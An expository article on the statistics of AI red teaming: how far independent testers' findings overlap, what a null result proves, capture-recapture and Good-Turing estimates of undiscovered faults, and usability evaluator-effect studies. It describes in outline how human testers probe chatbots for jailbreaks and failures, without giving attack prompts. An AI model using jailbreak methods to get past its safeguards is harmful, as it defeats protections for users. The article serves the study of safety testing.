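# Do human testers find the same vulnerabilities in AI systems? Agreement, reproducibility and the value of a failed search

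## Testers, findings and null results

In manual red teaming, people try by hand to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail or misbehave in order to learn its weaknesses. The system may be a chatbot, an image generator or a program that carries out tasks on a computer. A US executive order of 2023 called AI red teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The name comes from war games. In the Kriegsspiel that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from Kriegsspiel through American Cold War simulations to computer security and then AI.

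Developers often recruit several testers for the same system. The testers may report different problems, and some may find none. When testers do not find the kind of problem they were looking for, the search has produced a null result, and developers offer null results as evidence that a system is safe. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one. The overlap between testers' findings is one of the few clues to that likelihood.

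### What a tester does

The organiser first chooses the testers, gives them access to a particular version of the system and writes their instructions. Each tester then types an input, often into an ordinary chat window, and reads the output. If the system refuses or answers harmlessly, the tester tries again by changing the input or continuing the conversation. When an output looks like a failure, the tester writes it up. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a write-up at OpenAI usually includes the input and output, the category of problem, a risk level on a set scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

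A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what it should not, and a finding is one tester's report of one vulnerability. Many findings concern jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce output its safeguards should block. The testers may be scientists, doctors, academics or security professionals. Some exercises also include members of the public under controlled conditions. *Reality Check* (2025) presents this public testing as a complement to expert testing.

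The amount of work behind the words "we tested it" varies a great deal. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 of them about manual exercises. Some instructions told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others set out a detailed catalogue of harms. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. It therefore helps to fix a unit. A campaign is one tester's or one team's whole search from a fresh start, and it counts as a single trial however many inputs the tester types. (OpenAI uses the word more loosely, for a whole organised exercise.)

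### Four questions about agreement

Suppose tester A reports that a bank's chatbot disclosed another customer's address. People who ask whether testers "agree" about this could mean any of four things:

- Would tester B, working separately on the same chatbot, find the same weakness?
- If someone repeats A's inputs, does the chatbot disclose an address again?
- Do two judges who read A's transcript both call it a failure? One of them may object that the chatbot made the address up.
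- If both call it a failure, do they think it equally serious?

High or low agreement between testers can occur with almost any level of reproducibility and agreement between judges. A weakness that only one tester in ten finds may be reproducible every time once it is known, and every judge may rate it as grave. Low overlap between testers is therefore not evidence that their findings are spurious. Sometimes every tester reports the same behaviour, but the judges disagree about whether it matters.

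The same input can produce a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Developers also change their systems after release, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that an updated system may no longer show the risks found earlier. The natural measure of reproducibility is the reproduction rate, the share of repeated attempts in which a reported attack works again.

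Usability research, which studies how easily people can use software, separated some of these questions long before AI testers did. In *The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen (2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that evaluators of the same interface differed both in which problems they detected and in how severe they judged them to be. Hertzum and Jacobsen also supplied the standard measure of whether evaluators detect the same problems.

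### Any-two agreement

Any-two agreement is the overlap between two testers' findings, averaged over every pair of testers. For each pair, the overlap is the number of findings both testers made divided by the number that at least one of them made.

Suppose tester A has 20 findings and tester B has 15, with 6 in common. Together they have 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different findings, since the sum of 20 and 15 counts the shared ones twice. Their agreement is 6/29, or 21%, which is somewhat low but ordinary for usability research. In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 results and found a median of 27%, with a range from 4% to 75%.

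Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities there are, so the share each tester found can only be estimated. If the 29 known findings stand in for the total, A scores 69% and B scores 52%, but this method inflates the scores of small teams. Sauro points out that a lone evaluator scores 100%, and that two evaluators who find nothing in common still average 50%. Any-two agreement does not require the total.

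Unequal list lengths limit the agreement score. If A has 20 findings and B has 15, agreement can't exceed 15/20, or 75%, even if all of B's findings appear on A's list. The score also depends on how someone decides whether two reports describe the same vulnerability. For the same two lists, a strict reader who matches only 3 findings gets 3/32, or 9%, while a generous reader who matches 10 gets 10/25, or 40%. Sauro found only one study in his collection that stated its matching rule. Matching is surely no easier with chatbots, where two long conversations can exploit the same weakness in quite different words.

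### Kappa, and why it does not fit discovery

Kappa suits a different task. Two judges go through the same fixed set of items and each answers yes or no for every one, for instance whether a transcript shows a failure. The plain share of items on which they agree flatters them, because two people answering at random would also agree some of the time. Kappa removes the part that chance would supply:

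$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Lewis and Sauro, in *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, give an example with 50 items. Both raters answer yes to 25 and no to 15, and they disagree on the other 10, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater says yes 60% of the time. Two raters answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the items. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but these cut-offs have no deeper basis.

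Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is rare. In another of their examples, two coders agreed on 50 of 52 comments, or 96%. Both answered no on 47 of those, so chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was 0.73. Transcripts from a well-defended chatbot could easily be similar, with a few failures among many harmless answers. Ratings of seriousness run in order from low to high, so a weighted version of kappa can count a disagreement between "low" and "high" as worse than one between "low" and "medium".

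None of this carries over to discovery. Kappa needs a count of the items to which both people answered no. For judges that count is plain, since both had the item in front of them. For testers it would be the number of vulnerabilities that both of them missed, and those are on nobody's list. Entering zero does not help. With A and B's figures and a zero in that place, kappa comes out at −0.61, as if the two had gone out of their way to disagree. Now suppose that the system really has 50 vulnerabilities, so that both testers missed 21. Kappa is exactly 0. If it has 100, kappa is 0.21. The two lists have not changed, and the answer depends entirely on a number that no one can observe. (Researchers have tried to estimate that number from the overlap itself, a method called capture-recapture.)

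### When every tester fails

Let $p$ be the detection probability: the chance that one tester, in one campaign, finds a given vulnerability that exists. The tester misses it with probability $1-p$. If a second tester searches independently, the chance that both miss it is $(1-p)\times(1-p)$, and for $n$ independent testers the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

This chance is under 5% when $(1-p)^n < 0.05$, which means $n > \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$. At $p = 0.31$ the right-hand side is 8.07, so it takes nine testers.

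| Detection probability | Chance that five testers all miss it | Testers needed to bring the chance under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 5 |
| 0.31 | 16% | 9 |
| 0.10 | 59% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 299 |

If half of all testers would find a weakness, the chance that five independent testers all miss it is about 3%. If only one tester in a hundred would find it, that chance is about 95%, so five failed searches are almost no evidence that the weakness is absent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 298 trials for the 1% case, but the exact solution is 298.07, so the chance that every trial misses the weakness first drops below 5% at 299.

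The same $p$ links null results to agreement. If two testers each independently find half of the vulnerabilities, they have a quarter in common and find three quarters between them. Their any-two agreement is therefore one third, even though neither has made a mistake. In general, the expected agreement is about $p/(2-p)$, so an agreement of 21% corresponds to a detection probability of about 0.34, which means each tester misses about two thirds of the vulnerabilities.

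The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on $p$ when $p$ is unknown and all $n$ independent campaigns have failed. The bound is the success rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. This approximation is called the rule of three.

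The rule came to prominence in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) took it from a 1983 paper co-written by the statistician Hanley and presented it to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. In published series of keyhole operations where no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, the upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, so a clean record over a few dozen patients did not rule out an unacceptably high risk.

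Eypasch and colleagues recommend the approximation for more than 30 trials, though it is still close at 20 (15%, against an exact 14%). Red-teaming exercises with human testers can be smaller than that. After ten failed campaigns, the approximation gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. After five, they give 60% and 45%, so the exact formula is the right choice with so few trials.

The bound limits the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed, but it does not show whether the system has a vulnerability. Ten failures are still compatible with a weakness that one campaign in four would expose, since all ten would miss it with probability $0.75^{10}$, just under 6%. The bound is also not a best estimate of that chance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who choose an upper bound to be cautious can go wrong when they use it in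 later calculations as if it were an estimate.

Kaur adds that the same model can have different success rates depending on how the testers search, what counts as a failure, which attacker they have in mind and how they sample the system's outputs. She weighs a null result by asking how much more probable it would be on a safer system than on a riskier one. For example, 520 prompts without a harmful answer are 0.77 times as likely on a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts as on one that fails once in 2,000, so this result should hardly change anyone's opinion.

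### What the formula assumes

To use $(1-p)^n$ as it stands, one must know $p$, $p$ must be the same for every vulnerability, and the testers must be independent.

The direct way to estimate $p$ is to run a positive control, which means giving testers a system with a known vulnerability and counting how many of them find it. Without such a measurement, the formula's result depends on an assumed $p$. The chance that all nine testers miss a vulnerability is 3.5% if $p$ is 0.31, but 63% if $p$ is 0.05. The rule of three solves for $p$, so it doesn't need an assumed value, but it still needs independent trials.

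Some vulnerabilities are harder to find than others, so using the average as a single $p$ in the formula makes the result too optimistic.

Testers who work separately may still not search independently, because people who have read the same published attacks or follow the same instructions tend to look in the same places. Feffer and colleagues argue that instructions limit the harms an exercise can reveal. To test the effect of wording, they gave 45 sets of instructions to one AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The attacker was a program, so the experiment is only suggestive about people. But if wording affects human testers in a similar way, shared instructions shift the chances of everyone who uses them. In the extreme case, ten testers try only the ideas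 on one list, so they all miss any vulnerability it doesn't cover, and the last nine failures add no information to the first.

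## Estimating undiscovered faults from the overlap between reviewers, 1972 to 2023

Since the 1970s, software engineers have tried to estimate how many problems no tester found. They did this first for errors in programs and design documents, which this section calls faults, and later for security weaknesses.

### Seeded errors

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the attempts back to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting artificial errors in a program before testing it. The organiser knows how many errors they planted, so they can count what share of them the tester finds. If the tester finds real errors at the same rate, that share also gives the number of real errors:

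$$\text{real errors} \approx \text{real errors found} \times \frac{\text{errors planted}}{\text{planted errors found}}$$

Suppose the organiser plants 20 errors, and the tester finds 10 of them along with 15 real ones. The tester found half of the planted errors, so the program probably had about 30 real errors, of which 15 remain. (A positive control for an AI system relies on the same reasoning.)

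The formula's weak point is its assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and others, who argued in 1984 that planted errors are much easier to find. In that case, the estimate is too low. If the tester who found half of the planted errors found only a quarter of the real ones, the program had 60 real errors and 45 remain, three times as many as the formula gives.

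The idea later reached computer security. Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, mention a 2016 proposal by Schuckert to inject vulnerabilities and measure the rate at which a company's security testers find them.

### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

In 1973 Basin added a second tester and used the first tester's findings, which were real errors, in place of the planted ones. Biologists already used this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second sample. If a fifth of the second sample is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

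Take testers A and B again, with 20 and 15 findings and 6 in common, and let $N$ be the unknown total. If B is equally likely to find any of the faults, whether or not A found it, then the share of B's findings that A also made should be close to the share of all faults that A found:

$$\frac{6}{15} \approx \frac{20}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A and B found 29 different faults between them, so an estimated 21 of the 50 remain. A found 6 of B's 15 faults, which gives A a detection probability of 40%, and B found 6 of A's 20, which gives B 30%. If they searched independently, both would miss a given fault with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and 42% of 50 is 21. Two competent testers working independently on a system with 50 equally findable faults would therefore be expected to show the same 21% agreement (6 of 29).

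The estimate is fragile, because it rests on six shared findings. With seven it would be 43, and with five it would be 60. If A and B shared nothing, the formula would divide by zero. It also tends to run high when the samples are small. Chapman's correction deals with both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

$$N \approx \frac{(20+1)(15+1)}{6+1} - 1 = 47$$

Eick and colleagues applied the method in 1992 to software inspections, in which several engineers read the same document separately and then meet to compare notes. The researchers had no document with a known number of faults, so they asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the reviewers thought they did. This is weak support, because the reviewers' impressions and the estimates both came from the same faults, and neither could reflect a fault that everyone had overlooked.

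Leverett and colleagues describe a version for security, which they credit to Geer (2015). A code review team finds vulnerabilities but leaves them unfixed, so that the quality assurance team searches the same set. The company then counts how many of them the second team finds again. Leverett and colleagues doubt the value of the estimate when developers are changing the code quickly, because the two teams may then be searching different sets.

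### When some faults are easier to find

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate allows for one tester being better than the other, but it assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, which is almost never true.

Suppose a system has 100 vulnerabilities. Each tester has a probability of 0.8 of finding any one of the 20 easy ones and 0.05 of finding any one of the 80 hard ones. On average, each tester then reports 16 easy vulnerabilities and 4 hard ones, and the two testers share 20 × 0.8² = 12.8 easy ones and 80 × 0.05² = 0.2 hard ones, or 13 in total. The estimated number of vulnerabilities in the system is 20 × 20 / 13, which is about 31. The two testers have found 27 different vulnerabilities, so the estimate implies that about 4 remain, when the true number is 73.

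The method underestimates the number of undiscovered faults because everyone finds the easy ones, which makes the overlap large and the search look nearly complete. The apparent detection probability is 13/20, or 65%, while the average over all 100 vulnerabilities is 20%. Using 65% in the formula for null results would suggest that three testers were enough, even though 59 would be needed for the hard vulnerabilities.

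Briand and colleagues describe four models, which differ in what they allow to vary. The letter h stands for heterogeneity among the faults, and t stands for time. Biologists catch more animals on some days than on others, and in an inspection each reviewer corresponds to a trapping day.

| | Faults equally easy to find | Some faults easier than others |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers equally good | M0 | Mh |
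| Some reviewers better than others | Mt (includes Lincoln-Petersen) | Mth |

Even Mth cannot represent a reviewer who is good at one kind of fault and poor at another, because it multiplies each reviewer's general ability by each fault's general ease of detection.

To allow for unequal faults, an estimator needs to use more than the size of the overlap. Chao's estimator uses $f_1$, the number of faults that exactly one reviewer found, and $f_2$, the number that exactly two found. For $t$ reviewers, the estimated number of missed faults is

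$$\frac{t-1}{t} \times \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Tester A made 14 findings that B did not, and B made 9 that A did not, so $f_1$ is 23 and $f_2$ is 6. The formula gives ½ × 529/12, or 22 missed faults, for a total of 51. (A common version leaves out the factor $(t-1)/t$. It makes almost no difference with thousands of samples, but with two testers it would double the number of missed faults to 44.)

This figure is a lower bound, and the two-reviewer case shows why. Suppose the reviewers are equally good and each finds a given fault with probability $p$, which varies from fault to fault. Then the expected counts are

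- $N$ times the average of $2p(1-p)$ for faults that one reviewer found,
- $N$ times the average of $p^2$ for faults that both found,
- $N$ times the average of $(1-p)^2$ for faults that both missed.

If $p$ is the same for every fault, $f_1^2/4f_2$ equals the expected number of missed faults. If $p$ varies, the true number is at least that large, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The bound applies to expected counts, so an individual estimate can still exceed the true number by chance.

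Chao's formula gives a lower bound, which can be far below the true number of vulnerabilities. For the system with 100 vulnerabilities, it gives 31 with two testers, no better than Lincoln-Petersen, and about 77 with five. The estimate is higher with five testers because they find enough hard vulnerabilities once or twice to indicate that there are many more.

The other common estimator for unequal faults is the jackknife. In its simplest form it adds $f_1 \times (t-1)/t$ to the number of faults found, which for A and B gives 29 + 11.5, or about 40. With two reviewers it adds at most half the number of faults they found, so if they found less than two thirds of all the faults, the estimate will be too low.

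### How the estimates did in trials

Checking an estimate requires knowing the true number of faults. Briand and colleagues used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. There, 25 software professionals inspected requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. Two documents concerned a cash machine and a parking garage, and two concerned software for satellite ground support. The experimenters had put 15 to 29 known faults back into each document. Six to eight people read each version. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more from those readers, applied the estimators to each team's findings and compared the results with the known totals.

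Most of the estimates were too low. The median errors for small teams were:

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0, nothing varies | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, reviewers vary | −45% | −34% |
| Mh, faults vary (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

Chao's estimators had median errors closer to zero but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high, including one with three inspectors that was 1,400% too high. The Chao estimator for unequal faults produced no estimate in about 13% of cases with fewer than four inspectors, because it requires at least one fault found by exactly two inspectors.

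Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and recommended the jackknife for four or more. With four inspectors, the average size of the bias across documents was 30% under M0 and 17% under Mth. Most of the improvement came from allowing some faults to be easier to find than others. Also allowing for differences between inspectors added little, but the inspectors were all experienced professionals, and a mix of novices and experts might give a different result. Biologists' rule of thumb is at least five trapping occasions, preferably seven or ten, where each occasion corresponds to one inspector.

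Bias corrections learned from some documents did not transfer well to others. If two-inspector jackknife estimates are 52% too low, dividing them by 0.48 should correct them on average. Briand and colleagues tried this on each document, taking the correction from the other documents. The variance of the estimates rose almost fourfold for two inspectors, and many corrected estimates were still off by more than 20%.

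These trials probably overstate the method's accuracy, because their "true" totals include only faults that somebody noticed at some point. For the satellite documents, those were the faults that surfaced in later stages of development. The real shortfall may therefore be larger. Briand and colleagues also cite a study in which the inspectors guessed what share of the faults they had found, with a median error of zero.

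The error was in the same direction in most other trials. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for 38 spelling and grammar mistakes in a text, and the plain estimate was too low. They then separated the mistakes that more than 40% of readers had found from the rest and estimated each group on its own, which brought the total closer but still left it too low. When they put the mistakes that only one reader had found in a separate group, the total was too high.

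Estimates can also be too high without any such adjustment. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents from a student project, containing faults the students had made naturally. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. A capture-recapture figure therefore can't safely be assumed to be a minimum.

In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator when some faults are easier to find than others. They also found a lack of experience with using the method in practice.

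In crowdtesting, a company posts a task online, and many paid strangers try the software and send in reports. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*, applied five estimators to 46,434 reports from 218 tasks on a large Chinese platform. Managers had already marked which reports described a real bug and which were duplicates. Wang and colleagues treated each small batch of consecutive reports as one capture and updated the estimates with each new batch.

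The best estimator was Mth. Its median error was −29% after a tenth of the reports, −11% after a quarter, −4% after half, and zero from 60% onwards. Closing a task once the estimate showed no bugs left to find would have saved about 30% of the cost in the median task and still caught every recorded bug.

Wang and colleagues took the true total to be the number of bugs reported by the time each task closed. An estimate that approaches the number already found will look increasingly accurate by that standard, however many bugs the crowd missed. The early estimates are a better test, and they are not impressive. After a tenth of the reports, guessing the median number of bugs across all tasks gave a median error of −26%, slightly better than the estimator. The study gives good evidence that the method can predict when a crowd will stop reporting new bugs, but it doesn't show whether the software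 still has bugs at that point.

### Testing as species discovery

All of these methods need a list of faults. Böhme asked what a tester can conclude from a search that finds none. He studied fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer repeatedly runs other software on generated inputs to see whether any input makes it crash or misbehave.

In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme recalls a meeting with a company whose fuzzer forms part of the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough. Individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

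Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, develops at length the idea of treating software testing as a survey of species. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest gets many specimens of the common species and few or none of the rare ones. In fuzzing, each input is a specimen, and its species is whatever the software did with it, such as the path it took through the code. Most species are harmless, but their frequencies help show how complete the search is. If a fuzzer keeps producing behaviours that have occurred only once, it has evidently not covered everything the program can do.

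The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. After $n$ inputs, with $f_1$ species that have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input shows a new species is roughly

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

To see why, we can imagine that any one of the $n$ inputs had come last. It would have shown a new species only if its species appeared exactly once among the $n$ inputs, which is true of $f_1$ of them.

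If a million inputs have produced 50 species that appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input produces a new species is about 50 in a million. If there has been no crash so far, a crash would be a new species, so Böhme uses the same figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The rule of three gives a tighter bound on the chance of a crash, 3 in a million, if the inputs are independent. Unlike the rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate also measures how much the search is still discovering.

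Böhme tested the approach by running a popular fuzzer, AFL, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew, even though AFL does not sample at random. It builds new inputs from old ones that triggered interesting behavior.

Böhme quotes Rushby's (1992) objection to any such extrapolation. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because it behaves almost the same under similar loads, but one changed character can send software down a completely different path. Böhme replies that modern estimators do not assume that nearby inputs behave alike. He grants that anyone can write a program with a branch so improbable that no random test will reach it, but says typical programs are not like that.

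That reply is reasonable for accidental bugs and random inputs, but it is less reassuring against attackers, who look for improbable branches on purpose. A particular input can be certain to cause harm even when the next random input is unlikely to.

### The 2023 objection, and human testers

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that methods of this kind fail for fuzzing. He imagines a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, and says it is unclear what anyone should believe about the vulnerabilities that remain. He argues that fuzzing campaigns cannot be compared the way an ecologist compares two catches of fish, because the captures are not statistically independent and it is often unclear when two crashes are the same vulnerability. One can ask whether a single fix would remove both crashes, but someone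 still has to decide whether changes to several lines of code are one fix or two.

Spring also points to results in the theory of computation showing that no general procedure can list every vulnerability in every program, and he finds no reason to think the supply is limited in practice. If he is right, there is no total $N$ to estimate. His argument does not rule out estimating a narrower quantity, the number of vulnerabilities that testers of a certain skill would find if enough of them tried. Overlap can only ever have been evidence about that number, because a fault that no such tester could find never affects anyone's list.

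Spring's point about identity applies to human testers, since somebody has to decide when two reports describe the same problem. With A and B's lists, a strict reader who matches 3 findings gets an estimate of 100 vulnerabilities, and a generous reader who matches 10 gets 30. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, avoid matching by looking at whether two inspectors' counts rise and fall together from one item to the next. This method needs many items, and a developer with one chatbot has only one. Even with 100 items and a true average of 10 defects per item, the estimate in their simulations had a standard deviation of 2.5.

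A human tester's inputs depend on earlier inputs, as a fuzzer's do, but for human testers the capture is a whole campaign. Two people who work apart and do not share notes can therefore come much closer to independence than successive inputs from one fuzzer. The estimate will still be too low if they have read the same published attacks, because their findings will overlap too much, and too high if they specialise, because their findings will overlap too little. If A looks only for leaks of personal data and B only for dangerous medical advice, their findings may not overlap at all, and Chapman's formula then gives 21 × 16 − 1 = 335 vulnerabilities.

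Böhme notes that his guarantees cover only the kinds of failure that the fuzzer can recognise. The same limit applies to human testers, who will not report an answer if they do not realise it is dangerous. The Good-Turing estimate transfers less well. Of A and B's 35 findings, 23 had one finder, so the estimate is 66%. But removing one of a million inputs barely changes the search, while removing one of two testers halves it. The 66% therefore describes what a second tester added to the first. If the system has 50 equally findable vulnerabilities, only 42% of a third tester's findings would be new.

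If neither A nor B finds anything, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is zero divided by zero, and Chapman's formula gives (1 × 1)/1 − 1 = 0 vulnerabilities, even if the system is full of vulnerabilities that testers almost never find. A developer could instead estimate the detection probability from the testers' minor findings and apply it to a serious vulnerability that nobody found. But that probability would be too high if serious vulnerabilities are harder to find than minor ones, which may well be true, especially if the developer has defended against them most heavily.

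## Usability evaluators who report different problems, 1990 to 2008

Usability research was the first field to ask at length how many people a search needs. In a user test, an evaluator watches people attempt set tasks, often while they think aloud, and lists the problems they run into. In a heuristic evaluation, a specialist checks the screens against a list of design principles, without any users, and reports what is likely to cause trouble. Each extra person costs money in either method, so companies wanted to know how many were enough.

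### Nielsen and Landauer's model

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, collected data from five user tests and six heuristic evaluations and fitted the same kind of curve to each. If an interface has $N$ problems and the average person reveals a share $\lambda$ of them, the number that at least one of $i$ people reveals is

$$\text{Found}(i) = N\left(1-(1-\lambda)^i\right)$$

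Here $\lambda$ is the same detection probability as $p$, and $(1-\lambda)^i$ is the chance that all $i$ people miss a problem. The curves fitted the data closely, and $\lambda$ averaged 0.31. At that rate, the first person finds 31% of the problems, the second adds 21%, and the fifth adds 7%. Five people together find $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84%.

The average conceals a wide spread. For a package of office programs, $\lambda$ was 0.12, so five users would reveal 47% of its problems. Expertise also made a large difference. Three separate groups evaluated the same telephone banking system:

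| Evaluators | $\lambda$ | Share of problems five of them would find |
|---|---|---|
| 31 people with no usability expertise | 0.21 | 69% |
| 19 usability specialists | 0.38 | 91% |
| 14 specialists who also knew this kind of interface | 0.58 | 99% |

Nielsen and Landauer also gave a way to estimate $\lambda$ and $N$ after only two people:

$$\lambda = 2 - \frac{\text{Found}(2)}{\text{Found}(1)}, \qquad N = \frac{\text{Found}(1)}{\lambda}$$

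Testers A and B average 17.5 findings each and have 29 distinct findings between them. That gives a $\lambda$ of 0.34 and an estimated total of 51, almost the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 50. The two methods use the same information, and both are less reliable when some problems are easier to find than others.

The model could again be checked only against the number of problems people had already found. Fifteen users of the office package revealed 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user. The fitted curve gave an estimated total of 166, but the real number could easily be higher because so many problems appeared only once.

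### The advice to test five users

The advice became famous through a web column, *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000). Nielsen wrote that five users find 85% of usability problems, and he told companies to run many small tests. By his curve, finding all the problems takes at least 15 users. He argued that a company that can afford 15 should split them into three tests of five and improve the design after each one. The second test would then reveal most of the problems that the first one missed, along with any that the redesign introduced.

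His reason was that usability testing exists to improve a design, not just to document its weaknesses. The number five also has an economic basis. In one of their examples, Nielsen and Landauer assumed that a test cost $3,000 to set up and $1,000 per user, and that each problem found was worth $15,000. The ratio of benefits to costs peaked at 3.2 users, although each additional user up to the fifteenth still brought in more than they cost. When they added $20,000 for producing a new version of the design, the peak moved to 6.7 users. A company that stops at five users therefore gets close to the highest return per dollar, but should expect to miss about a sixth of the problems.

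The column also limited the advice to sites that people would use in similar ways. For a site with distinct groups of users, such as parents and children, Nielsen recommended three or four people from each group.

Later tests showed that the detection rate for a particular product could be far from the average. In *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, Law and Hvannberg analysed tests of a platform for exchanging teaching materials, with 17 users across four countries. The average user revealed 14% of the 88 known problems. Forty-one problems affected only one user each, and none affected more than nine. At a detection probability of 0.14, five users reveal 53% of the problems, and it takes 13 to reach 84%.

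The same data show how much a small panel can overestimate its own thoroughness. The three people who tested the English version had an average detection rate of 40% when measured against only the problems those three had revealed, but 8% when measured against all 88.

Results also vary between panels of the same size. In another experiment, some randomly chosen sets of five participants revealed 99% of the known problems, while others revealed 55%.

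### Four evaluators and the same videotapes

A user test finds a problem only if a user runs into it and the evaluator then notices it. Nielsen and Landauer's curve for user tests is based on the number of users and does not account for the evaluator. They recognised that both steps matter but expected their model to remain a fair approximation.

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions, so any difference between their lists of problems came from the evaluators and not from the users. This variation is called the "evaluator effect". Together the evaluators reported 93 problems, of which 20% were detected by all four and 46% by only one. The average evaluator found roughly half of the 93.

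Severe problems were easier to notice, but the evaluators still differed in which ones they found. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that 41% of the severe problems were detected by all four evaluators who watched the tapes, and 22% by only one.

Each evaluator then chose the ten worst problems from the full list of 93, which included problems that only the others had detected. No problem appeared on all four top-ten lists. Eleven appeared on more than one, and four of those eleven had each been detected by only one or two evaluators. Evaluators could thus miss a problem on the tapes but consider it one of the worst when they read about it.

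The 84% is therefore a share of the problems that the evaluator is able to notice. If an evaluator can notice only half of the problems that users run into, they would find 84% of that half, or 42% of all the problems, by testing five users. Testing fifty users would bring them close to 50% but no higher, whereas a second evaluator might notice some of the rest.

Hertzum and Jacobsen's review, *The evaluator effect*, found similar disagreement across eleven studies, with average any-two agreement ranging from 5% to 65%. The effect occurred among novice and experienced evaluators, in simple and complex systems, and for cosmetic and severe problems. It also occurred with all three methods reviewed: user tests with thinking aloud, heuristic evaluation, and the cognitive walkthrough, in which an evaluator works through a task step by step using a strict procedure. None of the three was consistently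 better than the others.

Hertzum and Jacobsen traced the disagreement to vagueness. When the goals of an evaluation are vague, evaluators choose different tasks. Vague procedures lead to anchoring, in which evaluators stay close to their starting assumptions. When the criteria for a problem are vague, evaluators accept almost anything as a problem. They concluded that nobody can remove the disagreement completely, and that the simplest way to cope is to use several evaluators.

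If two evaluators report equally many problems and their any-two agreement is $a$, adding the second evaluator increases the number of distinct problems found by $(1-a)/(1+a)$. This increase is 57% at the median agreement of 27% in Sauro's collection, and 33% at an agreement of 50%. In the dissertation *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, 44 evaluators watched the same ten-minute recording. Their agreement on severe problems was 50%, and a simulation found that adding a second evaluator increased the number of severe problems found by 34%, close to the formula's 33%.

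### Professional teams on the same product

Jacobsen and colleagues had varied only the evaluator. Rolf Molich, a usability specialist, gave professional teams the same product in a series called Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE) but, in most of the studies, let them choose their own methods, tasks and users.

In CUE-1, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar program. According to Sauro, they reported 162 problems, only one of which appeared in all four reports, and any-two agreement was about 4%. In CUE-2, nine organisations evaluated Microsoft's Hotmail website and reported 310 different problems. Of these, 232 (75%) appeared in only one organisation's report, including some serious ones. At most two problems appeared in six or more reports.

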